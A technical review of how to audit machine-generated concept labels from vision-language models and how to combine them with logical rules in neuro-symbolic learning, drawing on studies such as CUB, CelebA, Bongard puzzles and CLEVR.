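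Checking labels for rare concepts requires large samples. With 50 pedestrian scenes, a measured recall of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.66 to 0.90. A sample of 200 images would contain only about ten pedestrian scenes, and if the annotator found eight of them, the interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.97. Precision takes less work to measure than recall because people need to check only the images that the annotator marked "yes", while recall requires searching the rest for scenes it missed.

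In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) choose images for machine labelling in a way that would also suit an audit. For each concept, half of the images come from those that most strongly activate a matching feature in an existing network. The other half do not activate the feature, and half of these are the ones most similar to the first group. The sample therefore contains many positives and difficult negatives. Because it overrepresents both, an auditor would have to reweight the results to match the real frequencies.

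*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested the object detector Grounding DINO at various confidence thresholds on 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects. The researchers measured how well the detector's boxes overlapped with the human ones, dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. They also computed precision and recall, counting a detection as correct if this overlap was at least 0.5. The best setting used a threshold of 0.30 for both the box and the match with the text, and its average overlap was 0.67. For comparison, VLG-CBM keeps any box with a confidence above 0.15.

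This test is stricter than a concept label requires, because a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian still gives the right "yes". It also left many concepts unchecked, because the researchers applied the same two thresholds to 143 concepts and COCO has human boxes for only 80 kinds of object. The overlap of 0.67 is probably a little too high, since the researchers measured it on the same images they used to set the thresholds. Measuring it on a second sample, kept aside until the settings are final, avoids this.

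Using a public dataset such as COCO saves labelling work, but the results may not carry over to other images. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem, in which a concept layer is trained on one image collection and used on another. They train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The better it does, the larger the concept error they expect on the new images. An auditor could run the same test on COCO photographs and dashcam frames before relying on COCO results for dashcam images.

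De Santis and colleagues save money by showing their VLM images in five-by-five grids, which makes the labels slightly less accurate than showing one image at a time. An audit that showed the VLM one image at a time would therefore overestimate the accuracy of labels produced in grids.

### Where the errors fall

Precision and recall are averages, and two annotators with the same averages can have very different effects on training. The annotator that missed ten of the 50 pedestrians has an overall recall of 0.80, whichever ten it missed. Suppose 40 of the 50 scenes are in daylight and ten are at night. If the annotator missed eight by day and two at night, its recall is 0.80 in both conditions. An extractor that fits these labels will learn to give pedestrian scenes a probability of about 0.8, which still counts as "yes". If the annotator instead missed all ten at night, the extractor will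 learn that night scenes contain no pedestrians.

Schmalwasser and colleagues support this distinction between random and consistent errors with a mathematical analysis. Their example of a consistent error is an annotator that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. They propose measuring both how many errors there are and how systematic they are.

The simplest way to find systematic errors is to compute precision and recall separately for each recorded condition, such as time of day, weather or camera. The next step is to break down the errors by which other concepts are present. Suppose that 100 of the 950 scenes without a pedestrian contain a cyclist, and that 45 of the annotator's 60 false alarms occur in them. The false-alarm rate is 45 percent with a cyclist and under 2 percent without one. The annotator seems to be labeling some cyclists as pedestrians, which can't be seen from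 its overall precision of 0.40.

With 21 concepts there are 420 such comparisons, counting each pair in both directions. Many would use only a few images, and some would suggest a problem just by chance. A sensible first step is to compare concepts that the rules treat as alternatives. The driving rule gives "stop" for either a pedestrian or a red light, so an annotator that confuses the two still produces labels that fit the rule.

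The rule also provides a partial check that needs no human labels. If the car should stop but the annotator found neither a pedestrian nor a red light, at least one of the labels for that image is wrong. A program can search the whole training set for such contradictions in seconds, but it can't find swapped concepts, which are the errors behind reasoning shortcuts.

### Three annotators on three datasets

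Debole and colleagues compared concept labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small version of LLaVA, with existing labels. The comparison appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. They gave each model the same fixed list of concepts for each of three datasets.

Shapes3D consists of computer-generated pictures of a single object in a simple room. Its 42 concepts are ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes and four shapes. The task label indicates whether the object is a red pill. The concept labels are exact because a program generated the scenes.

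Lu and Zhong used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, for their cost comparison. The task is to predict the person's recorded gender from the other 39 attributes. Some of these, such as "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat", are fairly objective, but others, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion, so a disagreement with the human label isn't always the annotator's mistake.

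CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), the bird dataset from the earlier sections, has photographs of 200 species, and the task is to name the species. The 112 concepts describe colours, patterns and shapes, mostly of individual body parts, such as "buff nape" or "striped wing".

The table gives precision first and recall second, averaged over the concepts.

| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
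| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No annotator is best in every case, and the results for Shapes3D are poor even compared with random guessing. If all values are equally common, an annotator that picked one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape at random would have an average precision and recall of about 0.12. LLaVA-Phi3 barely exceeded this. Grounding DINO found nearly two thirds of the concepts that were present, but on average more than four in five of its "yes" labels were wrong.

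The method used to convert CLIP's scores into labels helped its results somewhat. On Shapes3D, only the highest score in each group counted, so CLIP could never label an object both red and blue. On the other two datasets, the conversion relied on human labels, and someone without human labels would probably get worse results.

Debole and colleagues suggest that label quality depends on whether the VLM's training data included similar descriptions, as it probably did for hair colours and eyeglasses, and on whether the images resemble those it was trained on. They attribute the low scores on Shapes3D to its artificial images, since a VLM is unlikely to have trouble with colours and shapes themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the wording of the concepts may be another cause. The list distinguishes "azure", "blue" and "navy blue", and its sizes range from "miniscule"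 to "enormous", including "slightly big". A person shown only one image could hardly tell "big" from "very big". Testing the same colour words on photographs would help separate the two explanations.

### Why the bird figures are so high

Grounding DINO did far better on the birds in CUB than on faces, which is surprising because a buff nape is harder to spot than a pair of eyeglasses. The most likely reason is that both the human labels and the detector's labels depended on the species.

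Koh and colleagues made a version of CUB by majority vote for each species, and it also has 112 concepts. If Debole and colleagues used this version, as the number suggests, then all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. Anyone who knows the species could look up the expected labels without examining the bird. An annotator that does examine it may be marked wrong, for example if it reports no yellow belly because the belly is hidden.

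The detector may have received the same information, because Srivastava and colleagues designed VLG-CBM to search each image only for the concepts listed for its class. Debole and colleagues do not say whether they kept this step. If they did, and took each species' list from the human labels, the detector could not report a concept that the species lacks. Its precision would then be close to 1 however badly it recognised the concepts.

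If a fifth of the 112 concepts apply to a typical species, a detector that draws a box for a random 90 percent of the phrases it receives would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.90 when tested only on the concepts that apply. These scores are close to the published 0.97 and 0.90. When tested on all 112 concepts, the same detector would still have a recall of 0.90, but its precision would be 0.20.

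The rest of the table fits this explanation. Shapes3D and CelebA have only two classes each, so class lists would exclude much less. In Shapes3D, the list for red pills would leave out the nine other object colours and three other shapes, but the list for everything else would leave out nothing. In CelebA, most of the attributes occur in both men and women. Grounding DINO's precision was 0.18 on Shapes3D and 0.56 on CelebA. LLaVA-Phi3, whose prompt stated the image's class, also had high precision on birds, while CLIP, which was not given the class, reached only 0.53. De Santis and colleagues separately found that VLG-CBM's labelling by class leaks class information into the concept labels.

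The detector may still be good at recognising birds' features. A fair test would compare its labels for all 112 concepts in every photograph with labels that people gave to individual photographs. Until someone does this, 0.97 and 0.90 are weak evidence that a detector can label fine detail.

### A good classifier on bad scores

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues show how far concept labels and task accuracy can diverge. They compared CLIP's scores with expert-defined concepts on three datasets and trained a linear classifier on the scores.

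| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 24.4% | 75.8% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.0% | 90.1% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 58.9% | 95.6% |

The 24 percent figure shows that CLIP's scores matched the birds' attributes poorly, even though a classifier built on the same scores identified three birds in four. The figure can't be the share of correct yes-or-no labels, because most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird and answering "no" every time would score much higher. It therefore can't be compared with the precision and recall in the previous table, which also come from a shorter list of concepts.

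Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tended to attribute a bird's main colour to its other body parts. A vermilion flycatcher has a red body and black wings, but an annotator with this tendency would also score it highly on "red wing". The classifier can still use such scores. If all mostly red birds score high on "red wing", the score separates them from brown birds, whatever colour their wings are. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that even random projections with meaningless names can give competitive task accuracy. A fixed rule can't adapt to the scores in this way, so one that identifies a species by its black wings would fail.

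This 2024 finding was about CLIP. Selvaraj and colleagues themselves raised concept accuracy on CUB to 63.5 percent by training on a few human labels per class.

### Attributes, absences and numbers

The misplaced colours are binding errors, in which the annotator detects an attribute but assigns it to the wrong object or part. In a street scene, a red car beside a green traffic light could produce the label "red light". An auditor can check for this error by measuring false alarms for "red light" separately in images with other red objects.

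A VLM may also report two objects when the image gives evidence for only one, if the two usually appear together in its training photographs, as clouds nearly always do with sky. Images that break the pattern, such as a pedestrian on a road with no crossing or a crossing with nobody on it, expose this error. A random sample contains few of them, so it's worth searching for more.

Negation is a risk for annotators that compare an image with a phrase, because "no beard" contains the word "beard" and the two may have similar embeddings. Debole and colleagues found that "no beard" was among the concepts that CLIP-based models confused most with others on CelebA. This evidence is only suggestive, because having no beard also goes together with lipstick and heavy makeup in the photographs themselves. An easy precaution is to ask about "beard" and reverse the answer. Asking about both and counting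 the images that get "yes" for each would show how serious the problem is for a given annotator.

Counts are also difficult, because errors accumulate when an object detector counts pedestrians by counting boxes. If it finds each pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will find all five in a group only 59 percent of the time, even if it never draws a false box. Good recall for "pedestrian" does not ensure an accurate count, so a rule that depends on an exact number needs its own audit.

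### Bongard problems

The clearest evidence on relations and directions comes from puzzles that the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle has six simple black-and-white diagrams on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find the property that separates the two sides. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave 100 of these puzzles to eight VLMs, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

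One of their tests closely resembles concept labelling. The prompt named the two properties, such as "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise" for a spiral, and the model had to decide which one applied to each of the twelve diagrams. A model passed a puzzle if it labelled all twelve correctly in at least two of three attempts, or in its only attempt for o1. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed 30 of the 100 puzzles.

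This result is compatible with an accuracy of around 90 percent on individual diagrams, because a model that labelled each diagram correctly with a probability of 0.9 would get all twelve right only 28 percent of the time. That accuracy might be acceptable if the errors were random.

The errors were systematic. Claude and GPT-4o called almost every spiral clockwise. An annotator with such a default answer has nearly perfect recall for one concept and almost none for its opposite. In another puzzle, the correct answer depends on which side of a cavity in a shape a circle is on, but the models' answers tracked whether the circle was on the left or the right of the whole picture. A driving annotator that made a similar mistake might judge whether a pedestrian is on the road by whether the person is near the middle of the frame, which would be right in most images but wrong on bends.

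Solving more puzzles did not guarantee better labelling. When the models had to find the property themselves, o1 solved the most puzzles (43), but it did not lead in the labelling test. Several models mislabelled individual diagrams in puzzles whose property they had identified correctly. So a high rank on reasoning benchmarks is a poor reason to skip auditing a VLM's labels.

In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on puzzles made from photographs and on synthetic scenes. The models had to infer a rule from examples and apply it to new images. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, averaged 57.4 percent when prompted directly, where guessing would give 50 percent. The average rose to 70.9 percent when the model only reported the objects, properties and actions in each image and a conventional program searched for the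 rule. Some of the failures in direct prompting therefore came from reasoning rather than recognition, and concept labelling needs only recognition.

All these models are now old, and those that Debole and colleagues tested were also small. They avoided larger VLMs because of the compute required, and noted that such models might label better. Object localization has improved greatly since Grounding DINO, which makes this likely. The published error rates therefore can't be used to estimate a current model's errors, and a current model needs a new audit on the concepts in question. The older models' failures are still useful for deciding which images to include in that audit.

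### Acting on the results

An audit assesses each concept separately, and the remedy depends on the type of error. If precision is low and recall is high, a stricter threshold may be enough. If the annotator confuses pedestrians with cyclists, a more explicit question may help, followed by a new audit on fresh images. If it fails only in a recognisable condition, such as darkness, the labels for those images can be left blank so that the extractor does not learn the errors. People can then label some of those images by hand. Debole and colleagues developed a method to extend such labels to the remaining images, and they report more accurate concepts with as little as 1 percent of the data labelled by hand.

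## Combining machine labels with logical rules

An audit covers only a sample, so some wrong labels will remain in the training set after corrections. The logical rules provide a second source of information about the same images. For example, if the car had to stop, there must have been a pedestrian or a red light, even if the VLM labeled neither. Researchers can combine the labels and the rules in one training loss, or use the rules to correct the labels before training the extractor on them. They can also omit the extractor and use a VLM to identify the concepts in each new image and a program to apply the rules.

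### One loss for both

A joint loss adds the penalty for wrong concepts to the loss of a neuro-symbolic predictor:

L = −log p(y | x; K) + w · L_concept

L_concept = −(1/k) · Σ_i m_i · log p(l_i | x)

The first term is the task loss. In the second, l_i is the annotator's label for concept i, k is the number of concepts, and m_i is 1 if concept i has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w sets how much the labels count. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses a weighted sum of this kind with true concept labels, which machine labels can replace.

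If the labels are right, any positive weight makes the correct extractor a better solution than the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. The correct extractor then minimizes both terms, so the exact weight doesn't affect the optimum. It does affect the optimum when the labels contradict the rule.

The rules can enter the loss in other ways. The semantic loss, which *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) describes, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predicted concepts satisfy the rules. In the driving example it equals the task loss above. But as Marconato and colleagues explain, a network trained with the semantic loss predicts the task label directly and no longer uses the rules after training, so its answers can violate them. Logic Tensor Networks, another common design, convert the rules into arithmetic on degrees of truth between 0 and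 1.

### Choosing the weight

Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road at night. The true task label is "stop", but the annotator marks both "pedestrian" and "red light" as absent. Let p and r be the extractor's probabilities for the two concepts, treated as independent, and let S be the resulting probability of "stop". The car goes only if both concepts are absent, so

1 − S = (1 − p)(1 − r)

The task loss is −log S. The concept loss is the average of −log(1 − p) and −log(1 − r), which equals −½ log(1 − S). The joint loss therefore depends only on S:

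L = −log S − (w/2) · log(1 − S)

Its derivative is −1/S + (w/2)/(1 − S). This is zero when 1 − S = (w/2) · S, which gives

S = 1/(1 + w/2)

If the loss averages over k concepts instead of two, and the annotator's other labels cause no conflict, the 2 in this formula becomes k. The last column of the table uses k = 21, the number of concepts in the full driving dataset.

| Weight | P(stop), two concepts | P(stop), 21 concepts |
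|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

With two concepts and a weight of 0.1, the predictor contradicts the annotator and outputs "stop", but with a weight of 10 it agrees with the annotator and outputs "drive on". The two answers are equally likely at a weight of 2, or at a weight of 21 if there are 21 concepts. A weight that worked in one project can therefore be far too high or too low in another with a different number of concepts, or in code that sums the concept losses instead of averaging them.

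These values are for an annotator that misses every pedestrian in scenes of this kind. If it missed only a fifth of them, at random, and labelled the rest correctly, the optimal probability of "stop" for such scenes would be 0.93 at a weight of 1 and still 0.83 at a weight of 10. The choice of weight matters most when errors are systematic.

A small weight on the annotator's labels is enough to rule out the swapped extractor and does little damage when the annotator misses something. But it assumes the rules and task labels are reliable. Suppose the car stopped for a fallen tree, which the rule doesn't mention. The annotator correctly reports no pedestrian and no red light, but with a small weight, the rule would push the extractor to report one anyway. A very small weight also slows learning, so training may end before the annotator's labels have had much effect.

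Task accuracy is a poor guide to the right weight. In the night scene, a smaller weight always gives higher task accuracy. It is better to train with several weights and compare the resulting concepts with hand-made labels not used in training, such as part of the audit sample.

The weight can also differ between labels. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (2026) uses concept values that a language model produced from phone sensor data. It multiplies each value's loss by a confidence score between 0 and 1 based on consistency, and ignores missing values. The same could be done for images, but it would help only if the annotator were less consistent when it was wrong. This was not true of the VLMs that called almost every spiral clockwise, since they repeated the same error consistently.

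No choice of weight determines which concept the extractor should report in the night scene, because the loss depends only on S. At a weight of 0.1, the loss is the same whether the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95 and "red light" zero, or the reverse. It is also the same if the extractor gives each a probability of 0.78, which implies that both are more likely than not to be present. An extractor that treats concepts as independent can't represent the correct conclusion, which is that one of the two is probably there but it is unclear which. Independence is commonly assumed because the extractor then needs only 21 probabilities instead of one for each of more than two million combinations. Which concept the extractor reports has to be determined by other images or by its state when the rules are introduced.

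### Labels first, rules second

The extractor can first learn from the machine labels alone and then continue training with the rules. This order matters because the task loss has several equally good solutions. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), ordinary gradient-based training has no mechanism for escaping a reasoning shortcut once it has reached one. Pretraining on the machine labels lets the second stage start close to the intended solution.

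It can also resolve the night scene. Suppose that after pretraining the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.10 and "red light" 0.02. Both are low because the annotator labelled such scenes as empty, but "pedestrian" is higher because the figure in the road still looks a little like the pedestrians in daytime images. The task loss pushes both probabilities up. Networks usually compute each probability from an unbounded score, and the gradients on the two scores are in the ratio p to r, so the score for "pedestrian" initially rises five times as fast. If training could adjust the two scores freely for this image, "pedestrian" would reach 0.95 while "red light" was still below 0.03.

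The rule has corrected the annotator's mistake and attributed it to the right concept, but only because the extractor already gave that concept the higher probability. If red tail lights had given "red light" the higher starting probability, the same process would have led the extractor to assign a high probability to a red light that wasn't there. Without the labels, nothing in the second stage would correct this error. Keeping the concept loss with a small weight gives some protection for concepts that the annotator labels well.

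Training in stages has a long history in the field. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) introduced a system that answers questions about pictures of objects. The researchers trained it first on the concepts of single objects, then on questions about relations, and then on harder questions with the perception network frozen. In the last stage, they trained all the parts together. They found this order essential. The system learned its concepts from questions and answers instead of concept labels, so the result supports the order of training but provides little evidence about machine labels.

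Tiwari and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, train the perception network first and then pass its output to conventional rule-learning methods. They argue that separating the two stages completely avoids the optimisation problems of training everything together, but requires concept labels. They combine these labels with a network that learns from the images themselves, which reduces the share of the data that needs labels to as little as 1 percent.

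A VLM makes labels cheap enough that this saving matters less. The separation also has a different drawback when the labels come from a machine, because the rules never affect the extractor. An extractor that learned from its annotator to miss pedestrians at night would keep missing them, even if every such image had the task label "stop".

### Correcting the labels by abduction

Abductive learning uses the rules to change the concept labels. Abduction is reasoning backwards from an observation to an explanation, here from the task label to the concepts that could have produced it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), an early paper on the method, compares it to deciphering a script by trial and error.

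*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes a program that, for each training image, lists every concept vector the rules allow with the task label, then selects the one that best agrees with the extractor's current prediction. The extractor trains on the selected vectors as if they were true labels, makes new predictions, and the cycle repeats. If the first selection is wrong, training on it makes the same selection more likely in the next round.

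VLM scores could break this circle, because they don't depend on what the extractor has learned. The program would select the permitted concept vector that is most probable according to the annotator:

ĉ = the permitted c with the smallest value of −Σ_i log a_i(c_i)

Here a_i(c_i) is the probability that the annotator assigns to the value c_i for concept i. CLIP's similarity scores aren't probabilities, so they would first need to be converted to probabilities, for example with a logistic regression like the one Debole and colleagues fitted.

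In the night scene, suppose the annotator gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.30 and "red light" 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, both labels are "absent", which contradicts "stop". The rule permits the other three combinations of the two labels.

| Permitted concepts | Labels changed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian only | 1 | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 |
| red light only | 1 | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 |
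| both | 2 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |

The program selects "pedestrian only", which is correct. Counting changed labels would have left a tie between the first two rows. The scores contain information that the yes-or-no labels lose, so they are worth storing even if the extractor will train on the labels.

The annotator isn't needed for "go" images. Only one concept vector is possible for them, with no pedestrian and no red light, so if the annotator mistakes a shop-window mannequin for a pedestrian in one of these images, the program corrects the error. The concepts are uncertain only in "stop" images.

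Abduction has some practical advantages over a joint loss. It doesn't require choosing a weight between the labels and the rules, because the corrected labels no longer conflict with the rules. The rules can be any program that checks whether concepts fit a task label, whereas a joint loss needs differentiable rules. If abduction selects the corrected labels using only the annotator's scores, it needs to run only once, before training, and people can audit those labels like any others.

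The main disadvantage is that abduction turns a narrow choice into a firm label. If a red neon sign raised the score for "red light" to 0.35, "red light only" would have a probability of 0.245 and "pedestrian only" 0.195. The extractor would then be trained on "red light" and "no pedestrian" as if both were certain. It would be safer to leave both labels blank when the top two candidates have similar probabilities. Abduction also doesn't correct wrong labels that already fit the rules.

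A logical rule can allow many combinations of labels. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and a sum of 10 allows nine pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The method chooses a pair by comparing the images with labelled examples, and one example per digit can be enough. This works because images of the same digit look much alike, whereas images of pedestrians vary a lot more.

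The theoretical support for abduction is weaker than it first appears. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a proof that abductive learning reduces the risk of shortcuts if the measure of distance between concept vectors is appropriate. According to Marconato and colleagues' survey, the proof concerns a distance that is always zero, so the program treats all permitted vectors equally. If it chose at random from the three vectors that fit "stop", each concept would be present in two thirds of the labels. An extractor trained on these labels would be uninformative about "stop" images but not confidently wrong. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that VLM scores are a good measure of distance; whether they are depends on their accuracy.

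The survey also warns that abduction may not recover the true concepts. It reports that the method prevented all shortcuts in digit addition but not in the driving data.

### Reading the concepts without training

A VLM that can label the training images can also label new ones, so there may be no need to train an extractor. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. A prompted model identifies the concepts, which they call symbols, and an ordinary program computes the answer from them.

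They compared it with Scallop and ISED, two methods that train a network together with a program, on five tasks. The prompted models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the best result from training and the best from prompting for each task.

| Task | Trained | Prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits (Sum5) | 0.975 | 0.860 | +0.11 |
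| Evaluating a handwritten arithmetic expression (HWF5) | 0.966 | 0.710 | +0.25 |
| Working out family relationships from a text (CLUTRR) | 0.400 | 0.790 | −0.39 |
| Identifying a plant from a leaf (Leaf) | 0.823 | 0.509 | +0.31 |
| Answering questions about computer-generated objects (CLEVR) | 0.750 | 0.900 | −0.15 |

Training did better on three tasks and prompting on two. The gap on Sum5 reflects a small difference in how accurately the models read digits. If an answer is right only when all five digits are, and errors are independent, the prompted model read about 97 percent of digits correctly and the trained model 99.5 percent. Such differences have a larger effect on the answer when a program needs many concepts at once.

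Larger models generally did better. On CLEVR, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.25 with 3 billion parameters to 0.65 with 7 billion and 0.90 with 72 billion. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the prompted results would probably be higher today. The approach needs no training, but it does need a small number of concept labels because the prompts contained a few worked examples, such as nine for the shape of a leaf.

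Stein and colleagues then added 3 percent random noise to the images, which left them easy to read. On HWF5, accuracy fell by 0.21 for the trained model and 0.06 for the prompted model. On Leaf, the drops were 0.11 and 0.06. They conclude that training on a small dataset fits the network to that dataset's peculiarities. The noise put the trained model behind the prompted one on Sum5, but on HWF5 and Leaf the trained models had led by so much that they would have stayed ahead despite these drops.

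The trained models in this comparison learned only from task labels, so the experiment doesn't show how prompting compares with an extractor trained on both rules and machine labels.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Stein and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had used the correct symbols on the problems that it solved and the prompted model didn't. It had done so in only 14 percent of these cases on CLEVR and in none on CLUTRR. They call this "symbol hallucination". The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes it as a fault of prompted models, but Stein and colleagues found it in the trained networks.

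Some of these cases are reasoning shortcuts. In one CLEVR picture, the trained network labeled a large sphere as small, but this didn't affect the answer because the question was about other objects. Other cases occur because the program is incomplete. In a CLUTRR story, the prompted model extracted the correct family relationships, but the program had no rule for deriving the answer from them. The trained network incorrectly labeled Benjamin as Timothy's son, and the program derived the correct answer from that false relationship. Training had adjusted the concepts to make up for a gap in the rules. A joint loss with a small weight carries the same risk, as the fallen tree example shows.

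The Leaf dataset has no labels for margin, shape and texture, the leaf properties that its program uses, so the researchers hired ten people online. For each property, they selected 15 images on which Scallop's network and Gemini disagreed and only Scallop had led to the right species. The participants saw a description of the property and judged whether Scallop's reading was correct.

| | Margin | Shape | Texture |
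|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that judged Scallop wrong | 59% | 60% | 47% |
| Agreement between participants (Cohen's kappa) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The participants hardly agreed on texture, so the photographs probably don't show it clearly. For margin and shape, a modest majority was against Scallop. The participants needed no botanical training and spent about eight seconds on each question. Since the images came only from cases that Gemini got wrong, the figures don't measure the trained network's overall error rate. They are fairly weak evidence on their own, and the CLEVR and CLUTRR results, which rest on known symbols, are more convincing.

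A leaf label can also match the photograph and still be wrong for the program. One leaf was folded and looked oblong in the photograph. Gemini labeled it oblong, while Scallop's network labeled it elliptical, which is the normal shape for the species and what the program needed. A VLM labels what is visible, but some rules depend on properties that a particular photograph doesn't show.

Stein and colleagues accept that prompting won't always be enough. They recommend fine-tuning a VLM for specialised subjects that its training data didn't cover, and see a use for small trained models where computing power is limited. A car is one example, since it has to recognise a pedestrian within a fraction of a second.

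### Exact rules and imperfect readings

The program in such a system applies the rules without error, so the system's answers should stay accurate when the images change but the rules stay the same. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested this with three tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, computing the exclusive or (XOR) of a row of binary digits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and deciding whether all objects of the same shape also had the same colour. Each task had versions with three, five and seven digits or objects.

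Their method, VLC, uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to read the digits or objects. It compiles the rules into a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" operations, which computes the answer. They compared it with the same VLM answering directly, before and after fine-tuning on the answers to the three-object versions. Two other systems also separate reading the image from reasoning about it. In Prism, a language model reasons from the VLM's readings. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls other models. The table gives the accuracy in percent with three and seven objects.

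| Method | Addition | XOR | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM answering directly | 27 / 2 | 72 / 50 | 65 / 67 |
| VLM fine-tuned on answers | 80 / 1 | 100 / 52 | 100 / 58 |
| Prism | 50 / 31 | 51 / 51 | 58 / 56 |
| ViperGPT | 20 / 0 | 86 / 43 | 97 / 85 |
| VLC | 55 / 52 | 97 / 60 | 96 / 92 |

After fine-tuning on answers, the model scored nearly perfectly on two tasks with three objects but little better than guessing with seven, so it had not learned the rule. VLC kept most of its accuracy on two tasks but fell to 60 percent on XOR, where guessing gives about 50. Its circuit was still exact, so the errors came from misread concepts. A larger model should reduce these errors, since concept accuracy rose on all three tasks when Chen and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one.

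VLC's task accuracy can also be high when its readings are poor. With seven coloured shapes, its task accuracy was 92 percent but its concept accuracy only 62 percent. Chen and colleagues seem to count an image's concepts as correct only if the VLM read every object correctly. Many misreadings don't affect the answer, because a single pair of objects with the same shape and different colours is enough to make it "no". In XOR, two misread digits cancel out. No training took place, so these aren't strictly reasoning shortcuts, but anyone who reused the concepts under a new rule would face the same problem.

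Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the VLM on concept labels instead of answers, again using only images with three objects. On images with seven objects, concept accuracy rose from 62 to 86 percent on the shapes and from 49 to 75 percent on XOR, but barely changed on addition. Task accuracy on XOR rose from 60 to 84 percent. What the model learned from concept labels thus carried over to larger scenes, unlike what it had learned from answers. The labels were exact because a program had generated the images. With labels from another VLM, the gain would depend on their quality.

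### When nobody has written the rules

All these methods assume that the rules are known. Vision-Language Programs, the method that Wüst and colleagues tested on puzzles made from photographs, instead searches the VLM's readings for a rule that separates positive examples from negative ones. It ranks candidate rules by accuracy on the examples and breaks ties in favor of rules whose terms are more typical of the positive examples. For one puzzle, the search found the rule that the image contains something round, whereas the same VLM had proposed a wrong rule about abundance when prompted directly.

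The researchers tested five VLMs on five datasets, and the program search outperformed direct prompting in 20 of the 25 cases. The gains were largest on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes with complex rules, at 16 to 40 percentage points. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for Kimi-VL on the photographs of COCOLogic, where about 13 percent of its readings were also malformed. On CLEVR-Hans3, the search also let GPT-5 use fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. GPT-5 reached 68.3 percent with about 8,000 tokens when it used the search without extended reasoning, compared with 65.0 percent and about 98,000 tokens when it used extended reasoning instead.

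Because the rules are readable, people can correct them. Some of the rules found with Qwen3-VL for CLEVR-Hans3 depended on the colours red and gold, which happened to be common in the positive examples. Removing the two words from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3 percent. Another model often left out the size of objects, and adding a function that queried size directly brought accuracy to 96 percent. Wrong labels were harder to deal with. On Bongard-OpenWorld, whose examples contain many labelling errors, the search found rules that fitted the errors and failed on new images. Directly prompted models did better because their rules were vaguer.

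*Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the VLM to write the rule, while a trained network handles perception. The task is to decide whether a four-by-four Sudoku made of small images is valid. The VLM, Llama 4 Maverick, proposes a logical rule from three example boards. A Logic Tensor Network built from this rule then trains together with an image network on labelled boards. If the result isn't good enough, the VLM receives the score and tries again, up to 20 times.

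It found the correct rule for boards made of digits after 19 attempts, for English letters after 13 and for Japanese characters after 9. The three versions were worded differently but logically equivalent: two different cells in the same row, column or block can't have the same value. For pictures of clothing, it found only part of the rule before it ran out of attempts.

Afshari and colleagues made the search easier in several ways. They gave the VLM a fixed list of relations, such as "same row" and "same value", so it didn't have to invent any concepts. They also used a correct, hand-written rule to help choose the design of the image network. The search stopped when a rule reached an AUC of at least 0.95 on the test set, so the test scores of the discovered rules are not independent evidence. The AUC is the probability that the system ranks a random valid board above a random invalid one.

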